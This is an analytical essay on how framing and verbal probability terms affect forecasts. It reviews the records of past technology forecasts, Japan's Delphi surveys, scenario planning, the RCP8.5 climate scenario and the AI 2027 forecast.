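Breaking a hypothesis into parts tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes those cases more vivid. For example, Stanford students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader's support is 2 for powerful AI arriving by the end of 2026 and 8 for it not arriving. The judged probability of arrival is 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. Someone then lists three ways it could arrive: larger models, better training methods, and anything else. If each has a support of 1, the total support for arrival rises to 3 and the judged probability rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or about 27%, although the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

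A sceptic can use the same method to lower an estimate. If hearing about chip shortages, unwilling customers and new laws raises the support for "not by 2026" from 8 to 12, the judged probability falls to 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14%. A layered framework also lists ways a forecast can fail, so it might lower people's estimates whether or not they were too high. Experiments on breaking estimates into parts test whether this improves accuracy.

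Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing untypical examples of an event, followed by "or any other", could lower the event's judged probability. A forecast that mentions only far-fetched routes to powerful AI might therefore make powerful AI seem less likely than a forecast that mentions no routes.

### From the laboratory to published forecasts

Most of these experiments used short tasks about invented situations, and the participants, many of them students, had nothing to lose by being wrong. Participants who saw a chart of battery lives could also find the right answer in it, but readers of an AI forecast have no right answer to consult.

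Tests on warning labels came closer to everyday reading. In 2016 the European Union removed "can" from the warning that snus, a moist oral tobacco, "can damage your health". Nilsen, Friborg and colleagues (2018), in *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)*, showed Norwegians different versions of the warning. In a study of 196 people, removing "can" slightly raised the perceived risk of using snus for ten years, but not for one year. In a second study, of 423 people, removing it made no difference. Readers may already have taken "can" to mean "will", but the result is weak evidence for this, because people who saw no warning gave similar ratings.

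Averages also hide large differences between readers. Earlier studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz run by Kucharski, which more than 5,000 people took. Of the 19 phrases in the quiz, they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which officially means 40% to 50% in the UK. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, so swapping one for the other wouldn't make a forecast much clearer.

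Changing "could" to "unlikely" has a different drawback. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants and found that people thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability".

AI models now draft forecasts too, including most of the text of RAND's study of AGI, so how they use these words matters. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared people with ten language models and found that the larger, newer models could consistently turn such phrases into numbers. Those numbers may still differ from a reader's. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) gave the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a reader assumes about 65%. *How Unlikely Is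 "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a model's own view of whether a statement is true affects its estimate of what the speaker means, much more than a person's view does. A model that rates early AGI as probable might therefore change a cautious "could" to "likely" when it summarises someone else's forecast.

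## What became of past technology forecasts

The experiments on "can" and "possible" mostly tested readers and listeners, but forecasters might make the same mistake themselves, concluding that engineers will build something because they could. If this is the usual error, most failed forecasts should be cases where the technology arrived roughly on time but too few people wanted it or governments stopped it. Researchers have checked several thousand forecasts made since the 1960s and recorded a reason for many of the failures.

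### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the founding books of futures studies. It lists 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century, including human hibernation and the use of computers in business.

Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each innovation on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant that the innovation might still happen, and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted an innovation as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

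About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, while none of the other eight fields got above 50%. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict, which would be good news for AI forecasters. The evidence for this is thin because the nine fields share only 100 innovations, about eleven each on average, so a few lucky guesses could change a field's percentage considerably. The economist John Kay, who reviewed the same forecasts in the late 1990s, also notes that the forecasters missed cheap personal computers and expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central machine.

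Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, quotes them as writing that, for each innovation, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000. This is a weak claim, since one can find a responsible opinion in favour of many things. But they added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, or only that 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which Muehlhauser suggests could be anything from 65% to 90%.

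Muehlhauser prefers the first interpretation because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, each innovation had a probability above 83%. This inference relies heavily on a loose phrase, since the two lists could overlap even if innovations on the main list were more likely on average.

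Kahn and Wiener's list scores poorly under each interpretation. If they gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score would be 0.45. It would be 0.39 at 83% and 0.29 at 65%. All three are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They were overconfident unless they didn't mean the list as a forecast at all. The book denies that it is trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this to refer to its broad scenarios.

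Muehlhauser also doubts the result because nobody polled experts in 1967 on the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for judging which forecasts were daring and which were obvious. He also doubts it because many of the forecasts were vague. The judges agreed most about plain statements, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about ones like "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which is broad enough to cover almost any new exercise class.

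### What stopped the innovations that failed

An accuracy rate doesn't distinguish an innovation that nobody could build from one that nobody wanted. The table sorts twelve of the failures by the condition that stopped them. Four are the innovations that Albright's judges rated worst, and the other eight come from Kay's essay. The sorting relies on rough judgements made with hindsight, and several could be disputed.

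| Condition that failed | Innovations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Human hibernation for hours or days; human hibernation for months or years; programmed dreams; significant influence on the weather | Nobody found a reliable way to do it |
| Technical feasibility and cost | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Interceptors existed but were neither cheap nor dependable |
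| Economic viability (cost) | Personal flying platforms; giant supersonic jets; ocean mining; artificial moons to light cities; undersea colonies | Engineers built prototypes or smaller versions, which cost too much for what they offered |
| Economic viability (demand) | Automated grocery and department stores | Kay considered them feasible but unwanted |
| Political plausibility | Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining | Test blasts moved a great deal of earth, but the fallout made the projects unacceptable |

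Seven of the twelve forecasts failed even though engineers had shown that at least a basic version of the technology was possible. Forecasters evidently sometimes mistake a feasible technology for a likely one. But the proportion means little, because Kay chose memorable examples and Muehlhauser listed the worst.

A more useful test is to interpret the list as generously as possible. Suppose Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 of the innovations would be technically feasible by 2000. Since 45 arrived, another 45 would have to have been feasible but blocked by something else. At most ten of the 55 misses could then be technical failures, and the table already contains four or five. Confusing technical feasibility with economic and political plausibility could explain many of the misses, but it would have to explain at least 45 of them to account for the whole error.

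Some of the other failures were a matter of timing. Kay noted that cars still had petrol engines and that people still could not effectively control their appetite and weight. Battery-powered cars and effective weight-loss drugs have since become common. The forecasts for 2000 were still wrong, but someone judging them in 1999 could easily have mistaken a delay for a permanent obstacle.

Kay's scoring also shows how much the results depend on who judges the forecasts. He lists the forecast of a large expansion of nuclear power among the disappointments, because most electricity still came from fossil fuels. Yet nuclear plants supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, up from almost none in 1967, which many people would call a large expansion.

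### Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has a much larger record. Its government has run a Delphi survey roughly every five years since 1971. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Each question is about a "topic", a short description of a development that might happen in the next 30 years. The experts estimate when it will happen, and the median answer becomes the predicted year. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and the 1992 survey had 1,149.

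*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how these forecasts turned out. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which now runs the surveys. In 2009, twelve expert panels sorted the topics from the first five surveys into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". The members of each panel decided jointly, according to the article's 2010 Japanese original. A topic counted as partially realized if some of its content had come true, or if it had come true only on some interpretations.

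The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* found that about 70% of survey topics had been at least partly realised roughly 20 years after each survey. The share that had been fully realised was much smaller.

| Survey | Year of judgement | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
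| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting, because the questions changed. Topics about the widespread use of a technology, rather than its development or first practical use, rose from 19% of the total in the first survey to 27% in the fifth. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often chose "partly". The share of short-term forecasts, which are easier, also fell from 24% to 2%.

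The 70% figure doesn't measure accuracy either. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual years, because they often couldn't establish when a topic had been realised. A topic that experts expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2008 counted as realised, while one expected in 2015 counted as unrealised in 2009, even if it was on schedule. The surveys also included some rival technologies that could not all succeed, so nobody should have expected a score of 100%.

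The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) later used a more systematic method to check 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Its researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent experts a questionnaire about the unclear cases, and then held meetings to settle the verdicts. Again, about 70% were at least partly realised. The agreement is reassuring, though both checks used the same generous middle category.

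The forecast dates that Yokoo discusses were wrong in both directions. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body to exist by 1993. Experts surveyed in 1982 expected it by 1999 or 2003, depending on the group, and those surveyed in 1992 expected it by 2007 or 2011. But experts were too pessimistic about much of biology. Of the 46 life-science topics they expected in 2010 or later in the 1992 survey, 29 were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In the energy and space fields, only one or two topics were realised early.

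Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey forecast when people would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells. Their median answer was 2015. Yokoo points out that a few of them may have expected it much sooner, which the median would not show.

### The reasons for failure in Japan

When the panels judged that a topic was not realised, they also chose a reason: technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology, or low need. Technical problems were the most common reason overall, and their share rose with each survey. Social problems and low need were relatively common in the first two surveys, which had more topics with a social side.

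The reasons for failure differed by field. In medicine and health care, technical problems accounted for more than 75% of the unrealised topics in all five surveys. In energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, cost was a major reason alongside technical problems, and sometimes the most frequent one. Rival technologies mattered most in communications, where they accounted for about 30% of failures in the fourth and fifth surveys, according to the Japanese version of Yokoo's article.

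Yokoo gives 13 examples of important developments from the fifth survey that experts had expected by 2009 but that had not happened. The panels blamed technical problems alone for seven of them, including an HIV vaccine and room-temperature superconductors in industrial products. They blamed social problems for two, one of which was the disposal of high-level nuclear waste. Cost, low need and a rival technology accounted for one each, and the panels gave several reasons for the last, a higher survival rate for cancer.

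The experts who expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 were too optimistic about the science. They had not overlooked whether people would want a vaccine. Their error counts against the idea that forecasters mainly confuse feasibility with likelihood. Estimating technical feasibility separately from economic and political plausibility would not have corrected it, because a forecast built on an inflated technical estimate is still too high.

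However, counting the reasons forecasts failed exaggerates technical failure, because if nobody manages to build a technology, nobody finds out whether it would have sold or whether governments would have allowed it. Consider a hundred forecasts like the invented one about office work, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 for the physical, technical, economic and political conditions. On average, 10 would fail for physical reasons, 36 for technical reasons, 27 for economic reasons and 8 for political reasons, and 19 would come true. Technical failure is the most common, even though the economic condition is harder to meet once a technology reaches it (a 50% chance, compared with 60% for the technical condition). A forecaster who treated technical feasibility as likelihood would still be badly wrong, since 54 of the forecasts would meet the physical and technical conditions but only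 19 would come true.

The panels also gave reasons only for topics that were not realised at all. A technology that existed but had few users could count as "partly realised", and the panels then gave no reason. Over half of the topics in each of the last four surveys were "partly realised", so the count probably leaves out many commercial and political disappointments.

Some of the reasons the panels gave for failed forecasts also look doubtful. The 1987 survey forecast that electronic newspapers, delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcasting, would be in wide use by 2001. The panel attributed the failure to low need, but millions of people now read newspapers on the internet, so "rival technology" seems a better explanation. The panels were sometimes generous about successes too. The 1992 survey predicted AI "that mimicks the thought process in the brain" for 2017. A panel judged this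 partly realised by the end of 2009, although AI systems could then do very little that resembled human thought.

A forecast can be recorded as a failure because its topic was worded too narrowly. Several surveys asked about large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a non-crystalline form of the material, that would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The panels judging the forecasts recorded a technical failure, but solar power spread around the world using mostly crystalline silicon. Forecasters had been right to expect practical solar power but had named the wrong material, and the ninth survey no longer specified one. An AI forecast that names a particular method could likewise be recorded as a failure if a different method achieves the same result.

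The Japanese forecasting record shows that technical optimism is itself a large source of error, though confusing physical feasibility with economic and political plausibility may also be a large one.

### Checking the dates of long-range forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, compared predicted dates with actual ones. Her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology collected 761 usable forecasts, each looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, and were able to check 435 of them. A forecast of a single date counted as a success if the event happened before or after that date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

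By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Kahn and Wiener were right on 12 of 32, or 37.5%. This is lower than Albright's 45%, but Mullins's team checked a different selection of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts against a different standard.

Success rates varied more by forecasting method than by time horizon. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and games, and 16% for expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study published in 1964, so the 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, and economic forecasts 18%. The economic forecasts were mostly about whole economies, not whether a particular product would be profitable.

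Unlike Albright, Mullins has a baseline. A random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that the event happens at some point within a 59-year period. Mullins concludes that every method did better than this, but the statistical test does not support the claim, because it checked whether any method was significantly *worse* than guessing. None was, though expert opinion scored only 17% once the analysts had removed outliers, which is below the baseline. Quantitative trends clearly beat the baseline.

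Mullins also found that forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late. This does not rule out that forecasters routinely ignored obstacles, which cause delays, because the analysts could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened (236 of the 423 forecasts in the final sample). Events that experts predicted and that did happen occurred about six years earlier than predicted, on average, but 39 of the 58 expert forecasts had no recorded date of success. Counting only the successes makes these experts look too cautious, while the full sample suggests that they were too optimistic.

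The review also shows that a single word can determine whether a forecast counts as realised. Mullins's team would count a forecast that flying cars would *exist* by 2010 as realised, because somebody had built one, but would count a forecast that they would be *commonplace* by then as a failure. The forecast "we will have flying cars by 2010" could be right or wrong, depending on which of these the scorer took it to mean.

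About 41% of the checked forecasts were worded vaguely enough to require at least a moderate amount of interpretation. One predicted that by 1984 the military would have a light, rocket-type weapon that a soldier could carry. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. They also excluded forecasts containing words like "perhaps", so the results include few of the statements in which possibility is most easily confused with probability.

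### Energy costs that fell faster than expected

A forecaster who thinks carefully about economic viability can also be too pessimistic. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the European Commission's research news service, describes a study led by Jing Meng of University College London. The researchers compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of cell that use electricity to split water. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and others came from four models that projected costs from the passage of time or the amount of equipment installed. None looked more than ten years ahead.

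These forecasts included ranges, so we can check their calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost. CORDIS suggests that new climate policies and market forces may have sped up progress beyond what either past data or expert opinion implied.

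In this case, as in the example of subsidised rooftop solar panels, a political change altered the economic layer. Someone who forecast the spread of solar power in 2010 by multiplying a technical probability by an economic one might have done worse than someone who extended the growth trend. The economic estimate would have used costs that were too high, which would have lowered the forecast. Each extra layer adds another estimate that can be wrong. Still, six technologies over a single decade of strong climate policy are not much evidence about cost forecasts in general.

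### Separate dates for technology and use

Japan's eighth *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (NISTEP, 2005) came closest to a large trial of layered forecasting. It put 858 topics to experts, of whom 2,239 completed both rounds. For each topic, NISTEP asked when the technology needed for the desired function would be complete ("technological realization") and when people would be able to use it in products or services ("social application"). NISTEP told respondents to assume that no world war or economic catastrophe would happen in the next 30 years, so both dates were conditional forecasts.

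The experts treated technical feasibility and social application as separate questions. They placed 60% of the technical dates between 2011 and 2015, but spread most of the social application dates between 2011 and 2030. Topics with the same technical date often had very different social application dates.

The gap varied by field. In life science, no topic had a gap of less than five years, and 70% had a gap of ten years or more. In information and communications, almost 20% of topics had a gap of less than five years, and only about 10% had a gap of ten years or more. The shortest gap in any field was 3.5 years, for a search system that would use sensors to work out what someone watching a video wanted to find. If these estimates were right, a single rule such as "add ten years for adoption" would be a poor guide to AI.

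NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) again asked experts for two dates, but defined them differently. Technical realisation could happen anywhere in the world, whereas social realisation had to happen in Japan, so the gap between the dates included the time a technology would take to reach Japan. The experts expected about 70% of the 832 topics to be technically realised by 2020 and in use in Japan by 2030. They expected gaps of about ten years for medical treatments, regenerative medicine, hydrogen and nuclear energy.

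Some respondents separated the layers in their comments without being prompted. One wrote that a floating city at sea was already technically possible but would not happen because of cost and durability. Another blamed political pressure from the construction industry for the failure to build floating airports at Haneda and Kansai. A third said the problem was less that the floating city would not happen than that they did not want it to. One respondent said that sensors to monitor ageing structures from inside existed but had not spread, because they were expensive to maintain and their readings were hard to interpret.

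Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* examined how experts' answers changed when they took the tenth survey a second time. The median date changed for about 20% of the topics, typically moving two or three years later. Changes were more common for distant dates and for dates of use, so the experts may have been less sure about when technologies would come into use than about when they would become technically possible. The range of answers also narrowed for about half of the topics, which shows that the experts agreed more but not that their dates were more accurate.

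Nobody appears to have checked how accurate the predicted gaps were. The checks of Japan's forecasts described above stop at the seventh survey, and the separate dates began with the eighth. Many of the eighth survey's predicted dates have now passed, so researchers could compare the predicted gaps with the real ones. They would have to find out when each technology first worked and when people could first use it. The earlier panels avoided this because the dates were hard to establish. To learn whether separating the dates had helped, researchers would also need forecasts on the same topics from similar experts who gave only one date.

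Even then, the test would not show whether experts could predict how widely a technology would be used. The eighth survey's "social application" required only that people could use a technology in products or services, not that many of them did. An expert could have predicted both dates correctly for an automated shop without foreseeing that customers would stay away.

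## The record of scenario planning, including AI 2027

Scenario planners write stories about the future, usually several, and use them to test decisions, whereas a Delphi survey produces short statements that can later be marked right or wrong. A typical scenario exercise starts with a decision and a year. The planners list the forces that will affect the result and separate the nearly fixed ones from the uncertain ones. They then write a coherent story for each combination of the uncertain forces and check how the decision would turn out in each story.

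*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies this method to AI. It builds five core scenarios, each with two possible endings, from two variables: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. It presents the scenarios as a map of plausible futures, not as a prediction of any one of them, so they cannot be given a Brier score.

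Scenario planners usually leave out probabilities on purpose. Managers who hear that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan for it and forget the rest, which defeats the point of writing several. Many planners also think they have no sound basis for assigning probabilities, a view Katzav holds about climate models. Without stated probabilities, managers have to weigh the scenarios privately when they set a budget.

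### Kahn's surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn made scenarios famous through his work on nuclear war at RAND. *The Year 2000*, his book with Wiener that contains the hundred innovations, also includes a "surprise-free projection", their term for a future that extends current trends and contains nothing that would surprise them. Kahn held that such a projection could be the most probable future and still be improbable, which gave him another reason to be careful with the word "likely".

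Suppose a planner describes 20 different futures that cover every possibility. The surprise-free one has a probability of 8%, and the other 19 average just under 5% each. The surprise-free future is the best single guess, but there is a 92% chance that something else will happen. The planner can accurately call it "our most likely scenario," but a listener would be wrong to conclude that it is likely.

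### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known success of scenario planning came at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario team in the early 1970s, described it in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. His team's first scenarios set out obvious uncertainties, such as a high or a low oil price, and managers found nothing in them to act on. The team then studied what the governments of oil-exporting countries wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground while demand kept rising. Wack concluded that a large price rise was close to certain and that only its timing and the response to it were uncertain.

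To persuade managers, the team also worked out what would have to happen for business to continue as usual. Wack called this the "three-miracle" scenario. Companies would have to find enormous new oil fields, exporting countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies. This was a layered argument without numbers. Each condition was necessary and looked unlikely, so the business-as-usual forecast was clearly doubtful.

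Arab exporters cut supplies in October 1973, and by January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. According to the usual account, Shell had prepared better than its rivals and rose from one of the weaker large oil companies to one of the strongest. Wack credited the scenarios with helping Shell slow its spending on new refineries sooner than its competitors did.

The Shell case is weaker evidence for scenario planning than its fame suggests. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios before the crisis. Shell also bought into a nuclear reactor business around the time of the crisis and lost heavily on it. Other people saw the shock coming without Shell's method, including the American diplomat James Akins, who published a warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973. There is also no comparison group, since nobody knows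 how many other companies wrote scenarios in those years, prepared for the wrong future and never wrote about it.

Shell's team seems to have been right to ask, as many oil forecasters did not, whether governments would permit as much oil production as was geologically possible. This is some evidence for examining political plausibility separately from physical feasibility. It is hardly any evidence about calibration, since it is one event and the team gave it no probability.

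Wack warned planners not to offer three scenarios along a single scale, such as low, medium and high growth, because many managers would take the middle one as the forecast, even if the planners had given it no probability.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is mainly about the accuracy of forecasts by 284 political and economic experts, but it also reports scenario exercises on the futures of countries such as Canada. Experts first estimated the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as Quebec staying in Canada or leaving. They then worked through more detailed stories of how each outcome could come about and estimated the probabilities again.

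The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. After the exercises, some experts' probabilities added up to well over 1, as support theory predicts. The effect was larger among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who interpret most events through one big idea and tended to dismiss stories that did not fit it. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the book, so the exercises did the most harm to the judgement of the better forecasters.

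When the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to more than 1, they are necessarily less accurate than they could be. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and an expert gives each a probability of 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Scaling each probability down to a third reduces the total to 0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11, or about 0.67, whichever outcome happens. This correction requires no knowledge of politics, so scenario writers who assign probabilities can avoid some of the error just by checking the sum.

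Studies that favour scenario planning have mostly measured its effects on people's judgements and decisions. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that students who went through a scenario process did better on a measure of decision quality than students who used conventional planning tools. The scenario process also reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had transport experts judge long-term investments in freight infrastructure before and after using scenarios. The experts did not become less confident in their judgements. They rated an investment higher or lower depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just used, and after several scenarios they leaned towards more flexible investments.

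The preference for flexibility is probably a benefit, since a flexible port or road loses less if the forecast behind it is wrong. But the experts also changed their views after a single scenario, which is a story and not new evidence. Neither experiment compared predicted probabilities with actual events.

In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. This is the closest thing to a positive result on calibration. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so widening them tends to help, but they can also become too wide, and only a comparison with actual outcomes could detect that.

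### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The best-documented case of people mistaking a scenario for a forecast is RCP8.5, from climate science. It is one of four "representative concentration pathways" that climate modellers began using around 2011. The 8.5 is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that human activity would cause by 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold.

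*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) describes how RCP8.5 was chosen. Energy researchers write "baseline" scenarios, in which governments make no further effort against climate change, and "mitigation" scenarios, in which they do. RCP8.5 was at around the 90th percentile of the baselines published at the time, and was meant as a worst case even for a world without climate policy. Energy modellers knew this, but many of the climate scientists who used their numbers did not, and RCP8.5 became the "business as usual" future in many papers and news stories.

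The 90th percentile here is a rank among published scenarios, not a probability, because those scenarios weren't a random sample of possible futures. Even if we treated it as a 10% chance of emissions as high as RCP8.5's, that chance would apply only to a world without climate policy. If such a world had a 50% chance, and any serious policy would rule out emissions that high, their overall probability would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Calling the scenario "business as usual" ignored both the 10% and the 50%.

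Critics objected to RCP8.5 on both physical and economic grounds. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal, which is partly a physical objection. Revkin, a journalist who hosted a debate on the subject, quotes a conclusion that futures with such vast coal use were "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that falling clean-energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making the scenario less plausible every year. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it that year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within about 1% and arguing that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. But all four pathways were close together in those early years, so the match could not show which one the world would follow to 2100.

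Climate modellers have now dropped their old high emission levels. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. It states that the old high levels "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Many of the old low-emission scenarios have also failed, because emissions in the 2020s have been too high for them.

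President Trump responded that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, call this false. The paper came from a separate modelling project, and the IPCC had made no such admission. But Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" to say people had too often presented RCP8.5 as business as usual.

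The remaining dispute is over whether RCP 8.5 was ever plausible. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues that the scenario was implausible from the day it was written, and that saying it has "become" implausible protects scientists who used it for too long. He counts 105,000 papers that mention it and thinks perhaps most use it inappropriately, though a count of mentions can't establish that. Hausfather and colleagues accept that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but they think a doubling was possible and that policy and technology have since made it unlikely too.

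The choice of baseline changes how much credit climate policy gets. Under a middle scenario based on current policies, the central estimate of warming by 2100 is 2.8°C. That is about 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5 and 0.7°C less than under the average baseline of about 3.5°C. Hausfather and colleagues consider the smaller figure much easier to justify as warming avoided. Misreading RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore exaggerated both the danger and the later progress.

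High warming is still possible. In the new "High" scenario, governments roll back their climate policies and warming reaches about 3.3°C. The range is 2.5°C to 4.4°C because it is uncertain how strongly the climate will respond. According to *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* (MatthewDahlhausen, 2026), the final set published in September 2026 has no baseline scenario. It offers futures with less, current and more climate policy, which should make the old mistake harder to repeat.

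Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, saying these would need subjective judgements that the research community doesn't share. They do define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also admit that their judgements are conditional, since every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy. This assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios. These details are more informative than a label alone, but readers still have to guess how unlikely the "High" scenario is.

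### What AI 2027 assumed

Unlike most scenario planning, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents one detailed story, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. The team wrote the story one period at a time, discarded the first version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

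In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding, uses the result to speed up its research, and reaches superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and humanity dies out. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

The plot depends on assumptions in each layer:

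- Technically, OpenBrain trains a model with 200 times as much computing as GPT-4, and AI that is good at coding turns out to be good at speeding up AI research in general.
- Economically, customers and investors pay for all this. The leading company reaches $55 billion in annual revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026.
- Politically, China merges its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, and neither government stops the race before AI research is automated.

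Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that superintelligence would probably arrive that year. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The median can be later than the mode when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible. Suppose someone gives a 7% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027. Kahn made the same point about surprise-free projections. Kokotajlo and colleagues had not hidden their medians, but people remember titles, and the note came more than seven months after the scenario.

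### How the predictions have turned out

The team has graded its own predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gives each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, events set in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would happen about 32 months after it (21 / 0.65), around the end of 2027. The climax would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029.

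In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table sorts these results by layer, along with those from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared several groups of forecasters.

| Layer | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
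| Technical | The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, possibly more |
| Economic | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Economic | The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
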